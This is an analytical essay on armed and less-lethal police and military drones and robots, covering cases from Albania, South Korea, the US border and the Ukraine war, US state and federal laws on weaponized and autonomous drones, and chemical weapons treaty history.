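Police in Tirana, Albania's capital, dropped tear gas from drones during an anti-government protest on November 28, 2026, according to Telegraf.rs' *Pogledajte kako je policija u Tirani na demonstrante bacala suzavac IZ DRONOVA!* (2026). Burimi's commentary *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (2026) calls Albania the first country in Europe to break the taboo against doing so. One drone crashed, and a photograph of its electronics showed the name Specrys. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite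 për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* links that name to an Israeli company that makes systems for releasing tear gas.

If the label is genuine, Israeli gas-drone technology has reached a European police force. This may well be normalization, since each country that uses gas drones makes it seem less unusual for the next to do so. So far, though, normalization has spread tear gas to more places without leading police to use deadlier weapons.

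### The South Korean sentry gun

In 2006, South Korea announced a robot guard for its border with North Korea, the SGR-A1, made by Samsung Techwin. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that it could detect movement, tell people from vehicles, sound an alarm, and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets. The company's sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, listed a mount for a "lethal or non-lethal weapon" and an optional sound device meant to make intruders nauseous. Less-lethal weapons therefore can't have led to the machine gun here, because customers could choose either from the start.

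Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself is disputed. Lawfare cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organizations and a report written for the US Office of Naval Research, all saying that it had an autonomous mode. It also quotes the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot." Lawfare takes this to imply that the robot could decide.

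That reading depends heavily on the word "should", which an engineer might also use to explain why the robot had no such mode. The number of sources is not strong evidence either, because some may have repeated one another. Samsung denied that the gun could engage targets autonomously, and in 2013 it said that a person in a remote bunker had to make the decision to fire, according to TribLive.

The essay excerpted in Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry* concludes that nobody can be sure whether the SGR-A1 had an autonomous mode, and that bad press would have kept Samsung and South Korea from admitting to one. That is a reason to give the denial less weight, but it isn't evidence that the mode existed. An autonomous mode seems plausible, since a machine that already detects people and aims at them needs little more than a software change to fire on its own. There are no confirmed reports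 that an SGR-A1 has shot anyone.

Autonomy is better documented in a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis 2, a turret made by another company. The manufacturer and the South Korean military tested it extensively in autonomous mode, according to StrategyPage (2020). Its sensors can detect people up to three kilometers away. It has safety features to prevent accidental firing, but the manufacturer will change most of them if a customer wants software to control the machine gun. The turret has been exported, and it is unclear whether one has ever fired on people automatically. This movement toward lethal autonomy began with a gun on a military border, and less-lethal weapons played no visible part in it.

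### The American border

#### A sentence in a planning document

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sent Congress a long plan for its Predator B drones in June 2010. A paragraph on upgrades for 2016 and later ends by suggesting that they "could include expendables or non-lethal weapons designed to immobilize TOIs" (targets of interest). The public learned of this in 2013, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to obtain the plan. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Planned To Arm Drones On The Border* reported that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, then said it had no plans to arm its drones with weapons of any kind.

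The headline on that story goes further than the document, which mentions weapons once, as a possibility, and doesn't name any. By "immobilize", CBP may have meant stopping boats rather than people, since elsewhere in the plan a drone shadows a "target of interest" at sea until a patrol vessel can intercept it. EFF's worry was still reasonable, because the sentence would also cover a weapon for stopping people, and CBP had raised the idea without a public debate.

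None of CBP's ten drones carried weapons in 2013, and a Senate immigration bill would have required new ones to be unarmed, according to Mother Jones' *Department of Homeland Security Report Suggested Arming Border Patrol Drones* (2013). More recently, 404 Media's *DHS Plans to Buy More Predator-Style Drones* described a plan to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on more of these aircraft for surveillance. General Atomics originally built the Predator for the US military and designed it to carry weapons, but as far as anyone outside the agency knows, CBP has only flown it unarmed.

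#### Brinc's wall of drones

In 2018, Blake Resnick, the teenage founder of the drone company Brinc, made a video to promote a "Wall of Drones" along the Mexican border. Solar-powered boxes would hold small drones that could fly themselves and detect people. When a drone found somebody suspicious, a Border Patrol agent would question the person through its speaker and could use its Taser. In the video, which The Intercept (2021) obtained, an actor called "José" refuses to show identification, points a gun at the drone and walks away, and the drone shoots him in the back with a Taser.

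The drone would have flown autonomously and a human agent would have fired the weapon, though the software would also have influenced the agent by picking out the person. Resnick's patent named the X26 as the Taser and listed many alternative weapons, from pepper spray and rubber bullets to lasers and particle beams.

Resnick later apologized and called the idea unethical. He said the Taser was meant for armed smugglers and "designed to be used instead of a bullet", according to AviationPros' *Brinc Drones CEO Apologizes for Long-Abandoned Attack Drones Project* (2022). The video only partly supports this. José has a gun, but he is walking away when the drone shoots him, and an agent at a safe distance would have little reason to fire at him then.

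The plan also did not account for how briefly a Taser stops someone. Under the patent, the five-second shock was supposed to hold people until agents arrived, but Resnick introduced the video from what he called one of the most desolate parts of the border, where agents could take much longer to arrive.

The system never worked, so nobody was hurt. Resnick told The Intercept that the demonstration was fake and that compressed gas had fired a dart carrying no high voltage. He had preliminary talks with a few possible buyers and dropped the project in 2018. Brinc now sells unarmed drones to police and promises never to build technology designed to hurt or kill. Faine Greenwood, a researcher on drone ethics, pointed out that such promises are not legally binding. Still, the company raised $25 million after moving away from weapons.

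#### Immigration agencies in 2025 and 2026

American immigration agencies have recently bought or sought less-lethal weapons, drones and robots, but there is no public evidence that they have combined them. ProPublica reported that a federal judge rebuked Border Patrol agents for how they used tear gas and rubber bullets on protesters in Los Angeles in 2025. Human agents fired those weapons. In a request for information on small drones, with responses due in December 2025, the Border Patrol asked about cameras and other sensors, according to Sweetspot's summary, *Level III Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

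In August 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced that it wanted to spend up to $2 million on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The notice, quoted in Barr's *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026), describes a remotely operated machine for inspecting places that may be dangerous to staff. Nothing in the notice suggests that the robot would be armed, and ICE had not yet made a purchase, according to TNW's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition*.

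That same week, ICE moved to buy 6,000 gloves that give electric shocks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ICE published the notice hours after 16 senators had urged it to cancel the plan. The gloves are not a form of remote force, since an officer has to touch someone to use them. But the episode suggests that objections from Congress may not be enough to stop ICE if it wants to arm a robot.

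A lack of money is also unlikely to stop agencies from arming their machines. A 2025 law gave ICE's parent department an extra $170 billion for immigration enforcement, detention and border security, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Armed for Violence* (2026). Because the agencies have access to money, machines and less-lethal weapons, their apparent restraint is some evidence that machines can be kept unarmed, though it may only mean that nobody has asked to arm them yet.

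### Which way the cases point

| Case | Who controls the force | What came next | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza gas drones, 2018 | Remote operator | Gas drones in Israel; small armed drones during the war | Less-lethal before lethal, but no causal link shown |
| Hebron turret, 2022 | Software tracks, soldier fires | Similar turrets at Aroub camp | Reverse: rifle-aiming technology put to less-lethal use |
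| Indian gas drones, 2024 | Apparently a remote operator | More tear gas and water cannon | Neither |
| Albanian gas drones, 2026 | Apparently a remote operator | Too recent to know | Neither |
| SGR-A1, 2006 | Disputed | Another company's gun with an automatic mode | Neither: both kinds of weapon offered from the start |
| CBP's plan, 2010 | No weapon fitted | More surveillance drones | Reverse: a military drone flown unarmed |
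| Brinc's proposal, 2018 | Software detects, agent fires | Unarmed police drones | Neither |
| US immigration agencies, 2025–26 | No armed machines known | Robot dog purchase undecided | Neither |

None of these cases shows that less-lethal machines led to lethal ones. Gaza comes closest, but a war began after the gas drones were used and before rifle drones were first reported, and the war alone could have led to the armed drones. The West Bank turrets may eventually provide a better test. If the army let them fire live rounds at protesters, the ammunition would change but the place, the operators and the tracking software would not.

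## Where national and local laws draw the line on armed police drones

In Illinois, it is illegal for a police drone to pepper-spray someone whom its software has picked out as a suspect. In North Dakota, it is legal only if an officer, not the software, releases the spray. Federal law is unclear on this. The critics' fourth premise is that existing rules do not stop the carry-over from less-lethal machines to lethal ones, and assessing it requires knowing exactly what each rule prohibits.

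American lawmakers have drawn the line in five ways:

| What the rule depends on | Example | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's effect | North Dakota, 2015 | "armed with any lethal weapons" |
| The type of weapon | Illinois, 2023 | "chemical agent or irritant" |
| The type of machine | Federal ban, 2018 | "unmanned aircraft" |
| Whether a person fires | North Dakota, 2025 | "cannot be activated autonomously" |
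| The emergency | A bill in Congress, 2025 | "responding to an active shooter event" |

Most rules combine two or more of these. The federal ban, for example, depends on both the machine and what its weapon can do.

### The federal ban on "dangerous weapons"

Since October 2018, Title 49 of the U.S. Code has banned flying a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorization from the head of the FAA. The ban uses criminal law's definition of a dangerous weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, that definition covers anything used to kill or seriously injure a person, or "readily capable of" doing so, except certain pocket knives.

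A gun clearly meets that definition, but a less-lethal weapon may not. Some courts have classified stun guns as dangerous weapons. No court has directly examined which less-lethal weapons the term covers, so the Congressional Research Service calls the legality of putting them on drones "largely unresolved".

The injury data give some idea of how a court might rule. Impact rounds have blinded so many people that a court would find it hard to exclude them from the ban. A Taser seriously injures perhaps one person in 400, and a judge might find it capable of causing serious injury but not "readily" capable, though the stun-gun rulings support the opposite conclusion. Pepper gel is the most likely to fall outside the ban. The ban might not cover ramming either, because a drone used as a weapon isn't obviously "equipped or armed with" one.

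The ban has no exception for police. It applies to "a person", but courts often presume that "person" in a federal law excludes state governments, so a state police force might argue that it is exempt. A city department would have a weaker argument. DroneXL wrote in 2024 that police often have exemptions from the FAA's restrictions for specific uses, but gave no example involving a weapon.

It is also unclear whether the ban applies indoors, where the school drones fly. In the same 2018 act, Congress exempted drones flown underground for mining from FAA regulation, but the weapons ban contains no exemption for buildings, which suggests the ban could apply in a school corridor. A company could argue that the FAA regulates airspace and a corridor isn't airspace.

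Even for guns, the ban is closer to a permit system than a prohibition. It sets no criteria for authorization, so the FAA's head could approve a rifle under the same provision as pepper gel. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. In a letter asking Congress for stronger criminal laws on drones, the U.S. Department of Justice complained that the ban allows no greater sanction even for a fatal attack. An attacker who killed someone could still be charged with murder, but a police department that armed a drone and hurt nobody would risk only the fine.

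### North Dakota bans lethal weapons, then autonomous firing

North Dakota's 2015 drone law began as a bill that required police to get a warrant before using drones to search for evidence and banned all weapons on the drones. Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) reports that an amendment narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, which left police free to arm drones with rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *New North Dakota law allows police to weaponize drones* attributes the change to a lobbyist friendly to police and the drone industry. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019) quote the bill's sponsor, Rick Becker, as saying, "We were the first state to allow non-lethal weapons."

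The state seems to have had no earlier rule against arming police drones, so the law banned guns on them but did not newly authorize other weapons. However, lawmakers had considered banning Tasers and decided not to, and a police lawyer could later cite that decision as approval.

North Dakota's ban on lethal weapons for drones was still in place ten years later. This is weak evidence that a line between less-lethal and lethal weapons can hold, because the ban had hardly been tested. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2025 that no American police agency was using less-lethal armed drones, so North Dakotans had had no chance to get used to them.

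North Dakota rewrote the law in 2025, after a dispute over ground robots. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) and the attached Senate records, Representative Jared Hendrix first proposed to stop police from using drones or robots for several tasks, including hostage negotiations and gathering evidence without a warrant. Police objected, and the House committee replaced the bill with one that extended the existing drone rules to robots, including the ban on lethal weapons.

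That version defined a robot as anything artificial that "senses, processes, and acts using technology". Cass County Sheriff Jesse Jahner told senators that this would include body cameras. It would also include the local bomb squad's robot, which carries a "disruptor cannon" for neutralizing explosives. Jahner warned that because the cannon was a lethal weapon, officers might have to handle bombs themselves.

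The Senate then wrote the version that became law. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), police may use a less-than-lethal weapon carried by a drone or robot only if a person controls it remotely and it "cannot be activated autonomously". Drones still may not carry lethal weapons. Robots may carry them under the same two conditions, but only to neutralize something that might explode or to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or a serious injury. Before using force this way, an agency must adopt a policy naming who can authorize it. The House passed the bill 91 to 0 and the Senate 46 to 0.

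This is an unusually direct rule about autonomy, but it covers firing and not the choice of target. In the pepper-gas example, the software could pick out the suspect, follow him and aim, as long as an officer released the spray. The law defines remote control as direct control by "human action and decisions", and a court might find that an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen isn't deciding anything. But the law sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the officer to check the software's choice.

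The definitions also leave some weapons uncovered. A lethal weapon is one "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death", while a less-than-lethal weapon is one that creates no "substantial risk" of either when a trained person uses it. An impact round that often causes serious injury but wasn't designed to fits neither definition. Read literally, the law neither bans that round on a drone nor requires a person to fire it. A judge would probably resist that reading, but better drafting would have avoided the problem.

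North Dakota's new definition of a robot covers only machines that operate at least partly without real-time human control. Dallas police steered the robot they used to kill Micah Johnson, so a similar machine might fall outside the definition and the limits on lethal force. Lawmakers took the wording almost unchanged from TechND, a technology industry group that wanted to keep remote-controlled bomb-disposal units out of the law. But the exception for explosives makes little sense unless lawmakers thought the law covered those units.

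### Illinois bans both kinds of weapon

Illinois bans both lethal and non-lethal weapons on police drones, which avoids the argument over what counts as lethal. The Illinois General Assembly's *Drones as First Responders Act*, passed in 2023, added the ban to the state's law on police drones. FindLaw's *Use of weapons* reproduces the ban, which covers firearms, weaponized lasers, "kinetic impact projectile, chemical agent or irritant", and "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon". The list includes pepper gas, and the final phrase covers weapons not yet invented. The law doesn't mention autonomous firing, but the ban on weapons rules it out.

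Illinois's ban applies only to drones and only to law enforcement agencies. The law defines a drone as "any aerial vehicle" without a human operator aboard, so police could still put pepper spray on a ground robot. The Illinois Attorney General describes law enforcement agencies as public bodies with a duty to keep order and enforce criminal law, so the ban would probably not cover a private company flying pepper-gel drones in a school, as Campus Guardian Angel does in Florida.

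The Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), which Representative Angelica Guerrero-Cuellar introduced in February, would close that second gap by applying the same list of weapons to private operators. A House amendment to the bill ends the list with "projectile" instead of "weapon". That change would matter for a drone that gives electric shocks on contact or emits painful noise, because neither a shock nor a noise is a projectile.

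### California's veto

California's legislature passed a broader ban in 2024, AB 2681, which would have made it an offense to make, sell or operate "a robotic device equipped with a weapon", with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) quotes Newsom as explaining that police facing armed, barricaded suspects "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". The robots can drive suspects into the open or protect officers. The magazine observed that Newsom's explanation repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

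Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, who wrote the bill, said she felt "blindsided" by the late opposition, DroneXL reported. The bill had passed with support from both parties, and Weber planned to try again.

The veto is good evidence that legal permission for less-lethal robots can carry over to lethal ones. AB 2681 would have banned robots armed with guns as well as tear gas, but Newsom's example in rejecting it was that police already used robots for less-lethal force. The effect was limited, since the veto gave police no new powers and nobody responded by putting a gun on a robot. Newsom could also have asked for a bill that banned only lethal weapons. Still, critics can reasonably say that less-lethal robots made a ban on lethal ones harder to pass.

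Newsom's example involved robots on the ground. A law like Illinois's would not have covered them, so California could ban all weapons on police drones and still allow the tactic the governor wanted to protect.

Other proposals differ on whether to cover police. Governing reports that a Massachusetts ban supported by the ACLU and Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Spot robot, failed in the 2023–24 session. The ban had an exception for bomb squads, according to Gizmodo. *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill that would prohibit only civilians from arming remotely controlled and AI-powered machines. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts it with a Montana proposal that would have covered local police too. Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* describes a 15-line proposal to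 stop the city's police from using or threatening to use "a robot armed with any weapon".

### The De-escalation Drone bills

While some states have tried to ban less-lethal drones, several members of Congress want the FAA to approve them. Representative Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 3598, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*, in May 2025 with ten cosponsors. The bill would give the FAA two months to set up a trial of less-lethal police drones for mass shootings (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

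Under the bill, the attacker must be using guns or explosives to kill or try to kill people, and must be likely to continue unless someone uses force immediately. A knife attack would not qualify. Police must operate the drone, so Campus Guardian Angel's own pilots could fly it only for tests and demonstrations. Its weapons must be nonlethal, which the bill defines much as the Pentagon does, by what the weapons are designed and intended to do. The drone may also carry cameras, strobe lights and "targeting sensors".

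The bill reaffirms the 2018 ban on dangerous weapons, then allows drones to carry nonlethal weapons that may meet the ban's definition. So its drafters evidently thought some less-lethal weapons might be illegal on drones without FAA approval. The bill does not require a person to choose the target or release the spray.

Another problem is that Congress would be ordering an approval process before seeing the evidence. The FAA would have to assess whether the drones work in indoor shootings and report to Congress. Within 60 days of reporting, it would have to start writing rules for approving them, even if the trial had gone badly. It could still refuse individual applications.

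The range of emergencies covered has also changed between proposals. In 2023, Nehls proposed a research program covering any incident with a significant risk to human life in which a suspect could make matters worse (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2023). The 2025 bill covers only mass shootings. A 2026 Senate version from Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, seems to widen the range again. The Office of Senator Jim Justice gives "an active shooter or hostage event" as examples, names a Taser as a possible weapon, and says SWAT teams would get a streamlined approval process. Limits based on the type of emergency are easy to change because each new emergency resembles the last.

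The House sent Nehls's 2025 bill to its transportation committee the day he introduced it. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### EFF's conditions and the police reply

On November 30, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents were realizing no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too strong given Illinois's law and the federal ban, but it is true of ground robots in much of the country.

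In June, EFF said an effective ban must cover both drones and robots and prevent them from causing any bodily harm, including through "kinetic strikes, pepper spray, rubber bullets, or tasers". Its conditions also included that cities and states not buy armed machines. In an earlier statement, EFF opposed arming police robots and drones, whether a person or artificial intelligence controls them.

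A rule against bodily harm has two advantages over a rule against weapons. It covers ramming, which a ban on "equipping" a drone with a weapon might miss. It also lets a bomb squad fire a disruptor cannon at a suspicious package, because the target is not a person, but the rule against buying armed machines would need an exception for the cannon.

Police say that barricades and hostage-takings require exceptions. Jason Freedman, the police chief in Grand Forks, North Dakota, told lawmakers that a drone or robot could be critical in a school shooting, a bank hostage-taking or a kidnapping. But he was opposing restrictions on surveillance, and the benefits he described came from watching, communicating and keeping officers at a distance, so his examples are good reasons to have a drone but not necessarily to arm it.

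Newsom's barricade example is a better argument for a weapon, because a camera can't force an armed man out of a building. Without a robot to deliver the gas, officers might have to get closer, which could lead to a shooting. EFF's rule would prohibit using a robot this way. An exception for armed and barricaded suspects would allow it, but should require that the person actually be armed. Otherwise, it could cover anyone in a mental health crisis who refuses to come outside.

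### The same drone under each rule

The table applies each rule separately to the drone from the start of this section, then replaces its pepper gas with a gun.

| Rule | Pepper gas, officer fires | Pepper gas, software fires | Gun, officer fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban, 2018 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Illegal without FAA authorization |
| North Dakota, 2015 | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
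| North Dakota, 2025 | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Illinois, 2023 | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| California's vetoed bill, 2024 | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Illegal |
| H.R. 3598, proposed 2025 | Legal in a mass shooting, with FAA approval | Same | Illegal without FAA authorization |
| EFF's proposed ban, 2026 | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

Premise 4 is therefore weakest for police drones with guns, although critics most often warn about them as the next step. Every rule in the table would prohibit them, at least without the FAA's permission. Even if New Orleans had kept its draft manual, the police superintendent's signature alone would not have made it legal to put a gun on a drone. The main weakness in this legal protection is that a single federal official could grant permission without a vote in Congress.

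The premise is much stronger for ground robots. The federal ban and Illinois's law do not apply to them, and North Dakota permits lethal ground robots in emergencies. San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots is a local exception. A police department elsewhere could often repeat what Dallas did without breaking any law specific to robots.

Even fewer laws address autonomy. Of the laws in the table that took effect, only North Dakota's 2025 version distinguishes between firing by an officer and firing by software. Illinois doesn't need that distinction because its police drones can't carry weapons. But in a state with no law of its own, police could let software decide whom to spray with pepper gas if the federal ban doesn't cover it. The Constitution would still require the force to be reasonable, but a court would usually consider that only after an injured person sued.

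The requirement that a person, not software, fire the weapon may also be the easiest of these limits to pass. In North Dakota, police fought to keep their cameras, their bomb robots and their freedom to fly without a warrant. They did not ask in their written testimony for software that could fire by itself, and after the Senate dealt with their objections, no legislator voted against the bill.

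## What earlier weapons treaties did about tear gas and blinding lasers

Two weapons treaties from the 1990s give some evidence of whether allowing a less-lethal weapon in one setting weakens limits in another. American laws on armed police drones are too new to show this. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers that dazzle them briefly. Tear gas has since returned to the battlefield in Ukraine, apparently dropped from drones, while blinding lasers have hardly appeared in war.

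### Tear gas in Vietnam

Tear gas is a riot control agent, a chemical that irritates the senses but wears off soon after exposure. The most common type is CS. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned chemical weapons in war, but the United States, which had not ratified it, held that the ban did not cover tear gas.

In March 1965, the press revealed that South Vietnamese troops were using riot gas supplied by the United States. Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended this by pointing out that police forces around the world used the same gas. He said he did not expect troops to use it in ordinary combat.

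American soldiers were soon blowing CS into tunnels and dropping it on bunkers to drive people out into gunfire, and they sometimes followed it with artillery or bombs. The military bought thousands of tonnes of CS and packed it into munitions ranging from hand grenades to artillery shells.

Rusk's defence shows what critics of less-lethal drones fear, because a senior official cited police use of a weapon as a reason to allow it in war. Vietnam also shows why a weapon's own death rate can mislead. If gas drives someone out of a bunker and a rifleman shoots them, the gas has helped to kill them, but the death would be attributed to the bullet.

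In 1975, the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, and President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot control agents in war. Ford made exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war.

### Why police may use what armies may not

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states. It treats armies and police differently partly because of the risk of escalation. Soldiers who see a gas cloud can't tell whether it is tear gas or something deadly, and their commanders may respond with something worse. Police don't face that risk because rioters have no chemical arsenal. Governments were also unwilling to give up a tool their police already used.

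The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas in war separately from its general ban on chemical weapons. In a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith rejected the inference that tear gas is therefore not a chemical weapon. They argued that the United States had claimed tear gas fell outside the Geneva Protocol, and that the drafters almost certainly added the separate rule to prevent the same argument about the new treaty.

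On their reading, tear gas is a toxic chemical like any other, so it counts as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Howitzer shells filled with tear gas would fail this test because police don't use howitzers. A government fighting a civil war also couldn't gas its enemies and call it law enforcement, because anything that would otherwise be a method of warfare doesn't qualify.

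The howitzer test works less well for drones. Police in several countries have dropped tear gas from them, so a government could plausibly say that its gas drones were for crowd control. *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict* (Crowley, Dando and Jordt, 2024), a statement to the convention's member states, cites a related warning from the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The advisers wrote that sprayers, launchers and other systems that spread riot control agents over wide areas "increasingly resemble military equipment" and that someone could refill them with deadlier chemicals.

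Quantities are also hard to check because states must declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much. Crowley and colleagues want the OPCW to set guidance on quantities and decide which delivery systems the treaty prohibits.

### The Moscow theatre and sedating chemicals

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. On the fourth day, Russian forces pumped a sedating gas into the building and stormed it. They killed all of the roughly 40 militants, but about 130 hostages died, mostly from the gas. Russian officials said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and British scientists later found traces of two related drugs in samples from survivors. The authorities had not told doctors what the gas was, and many unconscious hostages suffocated.

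The gas killed roughly one hostage in seven, nearly 30 times the 0.5% limit that the Pentagon's advisory panel set for non-lethal weapons. It might still qualify as less-lethal under the National Institute of Justice's definition, which requires only that a weapon be less dangerous than a police firearm.

The gas may also have saved lives, since the militants' explosives could have killed almost everyone in the theatre. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas did not violate the hostages' right to life, but that the poorly planned rescue and medical care did.

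It was less clear whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the gas. The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" suggests that police may use them for more than riot control. Six years before the siege, Chayes and colleagues had argued that police could use only riot control agents, except to carry out executions. An opioid that keeps people unconscious after they leave the room would not count as a riot control agent.

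The member states did not settle the main question until December 2021, when they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement under the convention. Nobody can control the dose in a crowded room, because someone beside a vent breathes in much more than someone across it. A dose that puts one person to sleep can also stop another's breathing.

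Russia voted against the decision, which covers aerosols but not, for example, sedative darts. So the police exemption expanded to cover a much deadlier chemical, and other countries took 19 years to narrow it again.

### Tear gas grenades in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had accused each other of using chemical weapons, and in May 2024 the OPCW said the accusations were "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked it to examine samples from the front. OPCW teams interviewed witnesses and checked how Ukrainian investigators had collected and stored the samples, and two laboratories tested them separately. The OPCW published the results in three reports, in November 2024 (OPCW, 2024), February 2025 (OPCW, 2025) and June 2025 (OPCW, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit*, 2025).

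| Incident | Where the laboratories found CS or related compounds | Evidence of a drone |
|---|---|---|
| September 20, 2024, near Illinka | One grenade and the soil beside it | Soldiers heard a drone, then something landing |
| October 2, 12 and 14, 2024, near Mariivka and Illinka | All four grenades, and soil or plants beside them | Soldiers reported drones dropping them |
| February 28, 2025, near Mariivka | Two grenades, and soil and plants beside them | Soldiers shot down a drone and found the grenades at the crash site |

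The February 2025 incident is the best evidence that drones carried the gas. A Ukrainian soldier intercepted the drone's video feed and recognized the power lines near his position. Another soldier shot the drone down about 30 meters away. The laboratories found a trace of CS on its frame, but they also found a trace in soil 15 meters from one of the grenades. The drone had burned beside the grenades, so the trace on the frame could have come from the fire. The witnesses' account and the grenades at the crash site are therefore more convincing than the laboratory results.

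On October 12, 2024, the soldiers near Illinka had been under heavy shelling since early morning when a gas grenade landed by their dugout at about six in the evening. They put on masks, left by another exit and crossed an outside passage to a second dugout. The gas drove them into the open during a day of shelling. American troops had used gas the same way in Vietnam. Dutch and German intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that forcing soldiers out of cover "to be killed [with] conventional weapons" had become standard practice for Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025).

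#### Who dropped the grenades

The laboratories identified the chemical but not who used it. The OPCW said its first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the gas (The Moscow Times, 2024).

Ukraine published its own investigation of the September 2024 incident on November 17, 2026, and blamed Russian forces, partly because of a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed a gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls it the first investigation to link the gas to Russia's military. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), the investigators identified the drone as a Mavic 3, a commercial model. The OPCW found that the investigators' procedures met its standards but did not itself name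 a culprit.

Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which drones dropped at least seven gas grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. No court has tried the case. On November 25, the European Union and 34 countries urged Russia to stop using tear gas and other toxic chemicals in the war, and asked for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*).

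Russia denies the accusations. Its envoy said that Ukraine's report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*) and that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian forces using toxic chemicals (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*). But a reporter for the Russian state broadcaster RT presented separate footage of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainians, according to the UK delegation to the OPCW (2024). Together with the Russian-made grenades, this makes Russian use very likely.

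The scale is much less certain. Ukraine counts about 14,000 incidents, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical attention. The laboratories have tested seven grenades from five incidents, all in one district. These results can't confirm Ukraine's total, but they make it harder to dismiss.

There is also less evidence that Russia has started using deadlier chemicals. Reuters' *Ukraine war* reports an American accusation that Russia used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and the Dutch and German agencies agree. But the OPCW's laboratories tested the samples for a wide range of banned chemicals and reported only CS and related compounds.

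### Did the police exemption weaken the ban?

Critics of the exemption can argue that it made Russia's tear gas easier to obtain. Any country may make CS for its police, so factories, stocks and expertise exist legally. *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2026), by Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, says that a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, entered Russia's arsenal in late 2023 and helped attacks increase. A government that could not legally make CS would have found it harder to hide such a program.

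Expertise also moves from police to soldiers. *U.S. Military Use of Non-Lethal Weapons* (LeVine and Rutigliano, 2015) describes how reservists who used pepper spray in their police jobs taught other Marines to use it as the US Marines prepared to cover the United Nations' withdrawal from Somalia in 1995. Marines later used pepper spray to control crowds in the Iraqi city of Al Kut, where people eventually dispersed at the sight of the canister. This was much closer to policing than to combat, though the same training could have been used for either.

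Almost every country lets its police use tear gas, but very few have been caught using it in war. Between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, no army is known to have used it on anything like the scale seen in Vietnam. If police use were enough to weaken the ban on tear gas in war, violations should have been common.

A ban on police use of tear gas might not have stopped Russia either, because a government willing to break the treaty can get a toxic chemical without the police exemption. Chlorine, for example, is legal because industry needs it. Ukraine's statement cites an OPCW finding that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine in 2016, injuring dozens of civilians.

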